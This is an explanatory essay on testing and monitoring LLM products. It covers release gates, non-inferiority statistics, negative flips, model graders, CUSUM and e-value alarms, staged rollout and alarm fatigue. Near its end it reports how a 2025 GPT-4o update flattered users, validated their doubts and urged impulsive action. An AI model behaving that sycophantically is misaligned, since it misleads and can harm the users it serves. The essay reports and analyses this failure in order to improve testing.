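A regression suite needs different cases from a test of how good a system is. Hard cases leave room for a better system to score higher, but a case that the old version always fails can't reveal a decline. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a separate suite for each purpose.

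### Separate limits for separate risks

Chishti and colleagues designed a gate for companies that rely on another company's model, and it works equally well for a company's own edits. A "production contract" sets measurable requirements for one application. The regression suite groups its prompts by risk, and a "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and sends any violation to review. Their example is an assistant that writes server software:

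| Risk category | What the tests check | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complex code with database queries | Whether the code passes its unit tests | Over 95%, plus some mandatory tests |
| Structured output | Whether the JSON follows the required format | 100% |
| Security | Whether the code passes a standard security audit | 0% violations |

Separate limits prevent a gain in one category from hiding a loss in another. If the tax assistant gets 18 more calculations right out of 900 but leaks client data in 10 of 100 privacy tests that it used to pass, its overall score goes up.

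Limits like these can still miss problems. A fall from 99% to 96% would satisfy the 95% rule, and such losses can add up over many releases. The strength of the zero-violation rule depends on the number of tests. If the assistant passes 100 independent security tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 3% (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

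Chishti and colleagues tried the scheme only by hand, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. They used the web interface for Claude models, which did not let them fix an exact version, so they could not fully carry out the first step above. Structured output changed most between models; Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its output in extra metadata. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. They suspected a silent update, although with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance. The trial shows that a team can build such a gate, but not how often it would stop a bad change or block a good one.

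### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the firm asks each version the same 200 tax questions. The old version gets 160 right (80%) and the new one 154 (77%). Thirteen answers changed from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. The McNemar test uses only these 20 changed answers. If the new prompt made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would happen about 26% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

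Releasing the prompt on that basis would be a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7.4 points to a rise of about 1.4, so the prompt may have done serious damage. A gate that blocks only statistically significant harm also gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller, and almost any prompt would pass a test of ten questions.

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual null hypothesis, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains. The tester starts by assuming that the new version is worse by more than a stated margin, and releases it only if the data reject that assumption. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, which the tester must fix before seeing the data.

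Let $\hat D$ be the measured change in score, $\sigma$ its standard error, $\varepsilon$ the margin, and $z$ a constant that depends on the chosen error rate. The two rules differ by one sign:

$$\text{No detected harm: }\hat D+z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon\qquad\text{Non-inferiority: }\hat D-z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon$$

With a margin of three points, the new tax prompt passes the first rule but fails the second because its interval extends far below −3.

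*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates how often two rules would release a change that lowers the true score by 20 points, when the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule releases it 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

They also simulated a suite with 32 groups of 512 cases, in which the new version's loss exceeded the margin by a tenth in one group. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. Few of these releases would matter much because the excess was so small, but the simulation also shows how real harm becomes easier to miss when testers look for it in many groups, since they usually demand stronger evidence in each one to avoid false alarms. A non-inferiority gate doesn't need that correction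 if every group must pass, because a harmful change would have to pass in the group it harms.

A non-inferiority gate blocks good changes when there are too few cases. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a public digits dataset, the gate kept the old model every time, even when further training had improved average accuracy.

The right margin depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so statistics cannot set it. The firm might accept a two-point loss on the clarity of explanations but hardly any on privacy. Developers often skip this decision. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

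A developer can also get a failed prompt past the gate by rewording it and rerunning the same cases until one version passes. When Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same data, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The real effect is probably smaller, because successive drafts of a prompt resemble each other more than the simulated candidates did. The firm should still write its prompt using one set of cases, test the finished version on another, and collect new cases after a failure.

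### How many cases a test needs

Say the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each version gets its own random sample of questions, the number of cases per version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.160+0.177)}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}940$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

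Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number a lot. Each question now scores −1 if the answer gets worse, +1 if it gets better and 0 if its result stays the same. If 10% of the questions change result, a net fall of three points means that 6.5% get worse and 3.5% get better. The variance of these scores is about 0.10, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times0.10}{0.03^2}\approx 870$$

Pairing helps because some questions are harder than others, and with separate samples one version might happen to get more of the hard ones.

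The number of questions needed depends heavily on the share that change result, assumed here to be 10%. At 20%, the firm would need about 1,740. Singh found a median of 12% in public results for compressed models, with wide variation between benchmarks. A harder test does not necessarily need more cases. At a two-point margin, Singh's formula requires 749 cases for GPQA, a very hard science exam, and 2,164 for the easier MMLU, because more answers change on MMLU. Halving the margin always quadruples the number needed.

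(Singh presents these numbers as giving 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test, which must rule out a large improvement as well as a large decline. By the paper's own formula they give 80% for each side, and only about 60% for passing both. They are correct for a release gate that only has to rule out a decline.)

The 870 questions are also enough for a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin. If 10% of the questions change result, the new prompt passes when its measured score is less than about 0.9 points below the old one's. A new prompt that is truly as good as the old one then has an 80% chance of passing.

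The 870 questions are for one risk category. If the firm divides them among five categories, each gets 174, enough to reliably detect a fall of about seven points. Running each of the 174 questions five times averages out some random variation, but it is less informative than asking 870 different questions because the repeats add no information about questions the firm didn't ask.

### Negative flips

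A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips as a share of all $N$ cases:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{old version right and new version wrong on case } i]$$

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models on the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of cases were negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong, so slightly more must have flipped the other way. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of cases were negative flips, over a third of the problems that the old model had solved. Some studies, such as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under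 Version Updates* (2026), instead divide negative flips by the number of cases that the old model got right, which would make the HellaSwag figure about 14%.

Those models are long out of date, but negative flips still happen. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 public test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, in July and August 2026. They classed an item as reliably worse only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels, they found almost no changes under this rule, so chance can't explain the results.

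| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
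| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so an easier workload would probably have fewer flips.

A single run is a poor guide to which items got worse. Xu and Wu picked one run per item at random from each model and found 175 apparent negative flips, but only 87 of these were among the 202 items that had reliably got worse. A tester with one run per model would have missed more than half of the real declines, and about half of the flips they found would have been doubtful or false.

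The size of a measured drop also depends on the scoring rule. When Xu and Wu used a scorer that ignores small formatting differences, the 3.9-point drop in instruction-following shrank to 0.04 points. As with GPT-4's quotation marks in 2023, the damage depends on whether a program or a person reads the replies.

An error that an update introduces in one component may not affect the system's final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined cases in which a new retriever missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. Only 15% to 21% of these cases turned a correct final answer into a wrong one, mostly because the model had already been answering the other questions wrongly with the old retriever. Testing the retriever alone would therefore overstate the damage, so a release gate should also test the complete system.

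### Grading by another model

Tax advice can be good or bad in many ways, so the firm might ask another language model to grade it. To check the grader, people label a sample of replies themselves and compare their labels with the grader's. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 95% of replies are acceptable, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

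$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In *DART* (2026), a model grader looked for replies that had become more harmful after training. It matched the consensus of two people on 82.5% of 200 replies. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, which gives a kappa of 0.66. The two people had a kappa of 0.72 with each other. The grader came close to that, though a consensus is probably easier to match than one person's opinion.

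A grader can rank replies well and still be far too harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A release gate with a fixed pass mark could therefore block a change with one grader and pass it with another.

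Graders also change. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. If the firm compared last month's marks for the old prompt with this month's marks for the new one, a harsher grader would make the assistant seem to have got worse. The firm can avoid this by keeping the grader the same or by having the current grader mark both sets of replies. The scoring code also needs to stay the same. When Singh changed only the filter that picks out the final answer, one model's score on maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

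A newer model can be a worse grader. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and kept the prompt the same, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a rubric-based prompt, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. The firm would have to repeat its checks on a new grader with the exact prompt the firm uses.

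A team can detect a changed grader by keeping an anchor set of replies with fixed human labels and having the grader mark them again from time to time. A lasting shift in its marks must come from the grader, because nothing else has changed. When Li (2026) replaced one Gemini grader with another in *Who Drifted*, this method correctly identified the grader as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. Recalibrating the marks against essays with human marks removed almost all of a false 133-point decline, but the graders still disagreed about individual essays. Recalibration can therefore correct a grader's overall harshness but not inconsistent marking.

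Even a frozen grader can come to disagree with human judges if the replies it marks change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A grader that worked well on payroll questions may be bad at judging answers about inheritance tax. The anchor set won't reveal this, because its cases stay the same, so people also have to label recent ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes having people label about 300 cases a week to check whether the grader agreed with the majority label about as well as individual people did. The grader's agreement stayed within the human range throughout a large online test.

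### Removing one edit at a time

If a release with several edits fails the gate, the owner can look for the harmful edit by ablation, which means removing one edit at a time from the new version and rerunning the tests. In April 2026, Anthropic did this with lines of Claude Code's system prompt, using a broader set of tests than the one the prompt had already passed. An instruction to keep replies short caused a 3% drop on one test, and the company reverted that instruction.

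Anthropic wrote that the instruction had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Edits can do harm together that neither does alone, as in this invented example:

| System prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80 |
| Old prompt with edit A | 80 |
| Old prompt with edit B | 79 |
| Old prompt with both edits | 73 |

Edit A alone leaves the score at 80 and edit B alone lowers it to 79, so someone who tested them separately would expect 79 with both. The actual score is six points lower because the edits interact. Ablation would reveal this, because removing edit A from the full version brings the score back to 79, and removing edit B brings it back to 80.

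Ablation can miss harm when two edits do the same thing. If two lines each tell the tax assistant to be brief, and either is enough to make it leave out important exceptions, removing one line changes nothing, so the firm would have to remove both at once. Testing every combination would catch this, but ten edits have 1,024 combinations. An approach that takes fewer tests is to put the complete set of edits through the gate, ablate them one by one if it fails, and test pairs of edits that affect the same behaviour.

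Under the earlier assumptions, each ablation also needs about 870 questions to detect a three-point effect from one line. With a 5% cut-off, a firm that ablates 20 harmless lines should expect about one false alarm, so it should retest any suspect line on new questions before concluding that the line caused the effect.

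## Alarms on live behaviour

A release gate can test only the cases the firm thought of in advance. Once the tax assistant's new prompt is live, clients ask questions that nobody put in the regression suite, and the model's supplier may change the underlying system. The firm also needs alarms, which are automatic signals that a monitored measure has crossed a set limit.

### What the firm can measure

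| Measure | How the firm collects it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Software flags replies that decline to answer | The rate also rises when clients start asking for things the assistant should refuse |
| Format errors | A program tries to read every reply | A well-formed reply can still be wrong |
| Tool calls | Logs record which tools the model called and which calls failed | Fewer calls may mean that clients are asking simpler questions |
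| Complaints | Clients press a button or write in | Most clients never respond, and unhappy ones respond more |
| Graded samples | People or a model mark a random share of replies | Grading is slow or costly, and the grader can change |

Only the graded samples come close to measuring whether the advice is right, because live questions don't come with correct answers to compare against. Clients have no reason to report good advice, and they may not find out that advice about a deduction was bad until the tax authority writes a year later.

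The US standards agency NIST reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements by theme. Participants complained of a lack of good reference answers, which one of the reviewed papers describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also asked how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should lead to action, how to tell when a model has become stale and how often to check. One participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys.

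Rao and colleagues also found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Their publication is a catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, and it can't show how common each difficulty is. The participants were not a random sample, and the organisers worked from notes because they made no recordings. (The publication gives the total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.)

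Live measures also pick up both behavioural drift and data drift. If refusals double in the last week of January, the assistant may have changed, or clients may be asking it to backdate receipts before a filing deadline. Fixed probes, such as hourly log-probability tracking, help distinguish the two.

### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

Suppose people normally fail 2% of the assistant's graded replies, and the firm wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. A day's sample of 100 replies is weak evidence, since two failures and four failures are both unremarkable at either rate. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by adding up such evidence over many replies.

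Each graded reply gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 4% than at 2%:

$$x_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{0.04}{0.02}=\ln 2\approx 0.693 & \text{if reply } t \text{ fails}\\[2ex]\ln\dfrac{0.96}{0.98}\approx -0.0206 & \text{if it passes}\end{cases}$$

The chart adds the scores but never lets the sum fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit $h$:

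$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad \text{alarm when } S_t\ge h$$

One failure raises the sum by about as much as 34 passes lower it. At a 2% failure rate there are 49 passes for every failure, so the sum tends to fall and stays near zero, but at 4% there are only 24, so it climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would push the sum far down, and if performance then declined, the sum would have to climb all the way back before anyone noticed.

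The mean number of items between false alarms is at least $e^h$. With $h = 11.5$, that is about 100,000 graded replies. If the failure rate rises to 4%, the sum gains on average

$$0.04\times 0.693-0.96\times 0.0206\approx 0.0079$$

per reply, so it reaches the limit after roughly 11.5 / 0.0079, or 1,450 replies. A firm that grades 100 replies a day would wait about two weeks to detect the rise and could expect at most one false alarm in about three years.

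The chart detects larger rises in the failure rate sooner. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 230 replies, and 17 failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. Detecting a rise to 3% takes around 6,000 replies, because the chart's scores average zero at a failure rate of 2.9%, just below 3%.

The guaranteed mean of 100,000 replies between false alarms is very cautious. A fuller calculation for this case puts the true mean at roughly 20 million, and a limit of about 6.1 would be enough for a mean of 100,000. That lower limit would detect the rise to 4% in about 700 replies, half as many as the higher limit needs. However, the higher limit gives more protection if the baseline is wrong. If the true normal rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, false alarms would come about every 100,000 replies with the higher limit and roughly every 10,000 with the lower one. An error of that size is easy to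 make, since even 3,000 baseline replies leave a 2% rate uncertain by half a percentage point either way.

All these figures depend on failures being independent. If one client asks the same badly handled question 20 times in an afternoon, the chart counts one piece of evidence 20 times. The firm can avoid this by grading at most one reply per client per day.

An alarm limit that suits one model may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied CUSUM charts to long dialogues, with limits set on one model and applied unchanged to others. One detector did not work on the other models, and another, which did not need correct answers, caught few of the declines. The study concerned decline within a single conversation, but its baseline problem is relevant here. In one experiment, the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour were deteriorating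 from the first turn, so in most configurations no limit would keep false alarms to 5%.

### Why repeated tests raise so many false alarms

Many monitoring systems run an ordinary significance test on every measure at regular intervals. If a firm tests 200 measures every hour at the 1% level, and nothing ever changes, it should expect

$$200\times 24\times 0.01=48$$

false alarms a day. If a real change happens once a month, about one alarm in 1,400 is real. Dividing the cut-off by the number of measures (the Bonferroni correction) reduces the false alarms to about one every four days, but each test then needs much stronger evidence.

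A fixed alarm limit can be worse than a badly chosen significance level. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With a standard alarm limit of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI), a comparison of histograms that is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days at 200. The limit takes no account of sample size. With ten histogram bars and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so a monitor covering several columns will nearly always have at least one above 0.2. For other detectors, the published false alarm counts are the same with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

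Testing one measure repeatedly causes a similar problem. Li replayed stored replies as streams in which nothing changed, and rescored the anchor set's human-labelled replies as each stream ran. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant replies and 67% of the streams of summaries. The 5% error rate applies only when the test is run once, at a time fixed in advance.

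### Tests that allow constant checking

Anytime-valid tests allow constant checking because they use e-values, as Stability Monitor does. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed, so a large one is evidence of a change.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea as betting. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, she can't expect to make money, and the probability that her wealth ever reaches £$c$ is at most $1/c$. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the monitor's whole life, so a firm that sets its alarm at £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

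The tax assistant's scores already contain such a bet. Every failure doubles the gambler's money, and every pass multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. At a 2% failure rate, her average return is exactly fair:

$$0.02\times 2+0.98\times\frac{0.96}{0.98}=0.04+0.96=1$$

If the new rate is 4%, her wealth grows by about 0.8% per reply and reaches £100 after roughly 580 replies. With 200 measures, the firm can keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% by raising an alarm only when her wealth on one of them reaches £20,000. That takes about 1,250 replies, since the wait grows only with the logarithm of the target. The firm doesn't have to guess the new rate in advance, because the gambler may adjust her bets as she learns, provided she places each one before seeing its result.

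The lifetime guarantee makes late deterioration slow to detect. If the assistant works well for 10,000 replies before it deteriorates, the gambler will have lost almost everything, and she will need about 8,000 replies at the 4% rate to get back to £1. The CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its floor at zero in effect gives her a new £1 whenever she has less than that, but a CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. Some newer methods, including the monitor for credit-risk models in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), also restart their bets to avoid the delay.

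In Li's experiments, an e-value test raised false alarms 3% of the time on the same unchanged streams. It took a median of 498 items to detect a real change of grader model, compared with 130 for the repeated test. A calibrated version of the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low, but it detected that change in only 8% of runs on assistant replies and 40% on summaries. Li designed the e-value test and evaluated it on replayed data, so its performance on live traffic remains unknown. The paper calls the repeated test the industry default without giving evidence of how many companies use it.

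Li's other monitor, which tracks the product itself, shows why many measures are useful. Separate tests for each topic and criterion detected a drop in quality on one criterion in one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the grader marked 30% of replies.

### Using few correct answers, or none

The firm can stretch a small number of human grades by having a model grade many more replies and using the human grades to correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this method with an anytime-valid test. In its simplest form, the estimated failure rate is

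$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i)$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is the model's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), $\ell$ is the human verdict, $N$ is the number of replies that only the model grades, and $n$ is the number that both grade. If the model fails 3% of 1,500 replies, and on another 100 it fails three where people fail five, the estimate is 3% + 2% = 5%. A poor model grader makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

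The team tested this on a small question-answering model, with one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and the average error rate since the start rose above the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a test using only the human labels did so at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. The earlier alarms are a useful but modest improvement. In most of their experiments the team accepted a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would have made every method slower. An average since the start also responds slowly when a system deteriorates after a long good period.

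Tests that use no correct answers are less reliable. In an image-recognition experiment by the same team, the label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm, although errors had passed the permitted level. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) found that a method treating a model's guesses as correct labels had the opposite fault, raising a very confident alarm before the limit was passed.

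Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) take a more careful approach in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict which inputs the main model will get wrong, and raise an alarm when the share of high-risk inputs grows. The second model only has to rank inputs roughly. In tests on data such as house prices, it found between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that harmless inputs flagged by mistake don't become more common in use.

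This design has a serious weakness in detecting behavioural drift because the second model receives only the inputs. If clients ask the tax assistant the same questions as before and a new system prompt makes the answers worse, the second model's predictions will not change. It can flag unfamiliar questions, but the firm still needs graded replies to learn that the assistant has changed.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

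In a staged rollout, the firm gives a change to a small random share of clients and extends it to more if the measures stay acceptable. The other clients keep the old version, so the firm can compare the two on the same day. A filing deadline may change the questions clients ask, but it affects both groups. Automatic rollback restores the old configuration when an alarm goes off, without waiting for a person.

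Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, people can grade 100 replies a day, and a new prompt raises failures from 2% to 4%. With the cautious limit of 11.5, detection takes 1,450 checked replies:

| Share of traffic on the new prompt | Replies checked | Time to detection | Extra failures before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 a day, by people | 14.5 days | 2,900 |
| 5% | 100 a day, all from the new prompt | 14.5 days | 145 |
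| 100% | Every reply, by software | 3.5 hours | 29 |
| 5% | Every reply on the new prompt, by software | 2.9 days | 29 |

When people grade the replies, starting with a smaller share of traffic reduces the harm by a factor of 20 without slowing detection. When software can check every reply, as it can for format errors, starting small does not reduce the number of failures before detection, because the alarm needs the same number of replies either way. Starting small still limits the damage from faults the software doesn't check for, and from failures between the alarm and the rollback.

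A small first stage of a rollout often misses rare faults. If a new prompt leaks client data once in 10,000 replies, and a week at 5% of traffic produces 3,500 replies, there is a 70% chance that no leak occurs that week. The firm would then widen the rollout without knowing about the fault. A small first stage also misses harms that take longer to appear, such as advice that looks fine until an audit.

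Rollback prevents further failures but can't undo earlier ones. An agent may have sent a payment, deleted a file or emailed a client before the alarm. It may also have saved wrong notes to a memory that the old version will still read. Rollback is impossible if the supplier has shut down the old model, and restoring the firm's own prompt won't help if the supplier caused the change. Requiring a permission check before each irreversible action is safer than relying on an alarm.

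### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all. There is little data on this in AI monitoring (Singh's simulation counts false alarms but has no human operators), but hospitals have measured it. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The team examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

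Showing that nurses respond less when alarms are frequent requires measuring their responses as well as counting the alarms. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms needed no action, and on the ordinary ward 99% needed none. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the nurses may also have been busier at those times, and an observational study can't fully separate the two.

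Alarms can also overwhelm people when many arrive together. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the plant had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. A bad model update could also set off many alarms, since refusals, format errors, failed tool calls and complaints might all exceed their limits within an hour. The software should group such alarms into one incident.

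In its industrial guidance, Publication 191, the engineering users' association EEMUA suggests an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes per operator, with about 5% of alarms at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low. The firm's 48 false alarms a day would easily meet the ten-minute target. But a plant operator can often check a valve in a minute or two, while finding out why a model's refusals have risen may take an afternoon, so a software team can handle far fewer alarms.

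The process-industry standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator. By that definition, a measure that nobody has to act on belongs in a log. For each alarm that remains, engineers write down the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the response and the time available, and then rank it. The tax firm's list might look like this:

| Priority | Alarm | Owner | Required response |
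|---|---|---|---|
| High | A reply contains another client's data | Engineer on call | Switch the assistant off within 15 minutes and preserve the logs |
| Medium | Failures in graded tax answers cross the CUSUM limit | Head of tax | Check the grader the same day, then decide whether to roll back |
| Low | Refusals rise for three days in a row | Product manager | Read 50 refused questions within a week |

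The head of tax first checks whether the grader has become harsher, but rushing this check can lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made a grader stricter and waited only 50 items for the anchor set to show the change, the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs on assistant replies. Waiting 300 items reduced that to 10.

Many organisations have apparently not yet assigned responses to alarms. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly, and others asked who had the authority to act on it.

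## Changes that passed the checks and failed in use

A company can run release tests, try a change on a few users and monitor live use, and still ship something that makes its product worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each explained publicly how this happened to them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies don't say how many other changes went well, and some faults were probably never discovered. Outside reporters have checked only parts of the companies' explanations.

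### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The update combined several changes to training that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. In this kind of training, software scores the model's replies with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy. (A sycophantic model tries to please the user. This one also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.)

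The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, fixed test sets for subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that this version was called HH internally and stood out among several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

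Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than its testers' impressions.

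Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, three days after the rollout finished. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some people used the sycophantic version for up to five days.

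The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Readers cannot tell from their reporting which version contributed to which crisis, but HH was in use for only a few days, while OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August.

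Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's sycophancy results for the GPT-5 model that succeeded GPT-4o. The new model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI added an evaluation of emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

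### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults that summer came from the software and hardware that serve its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time:

| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The router sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September and complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
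| Corrupted text | A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | A bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

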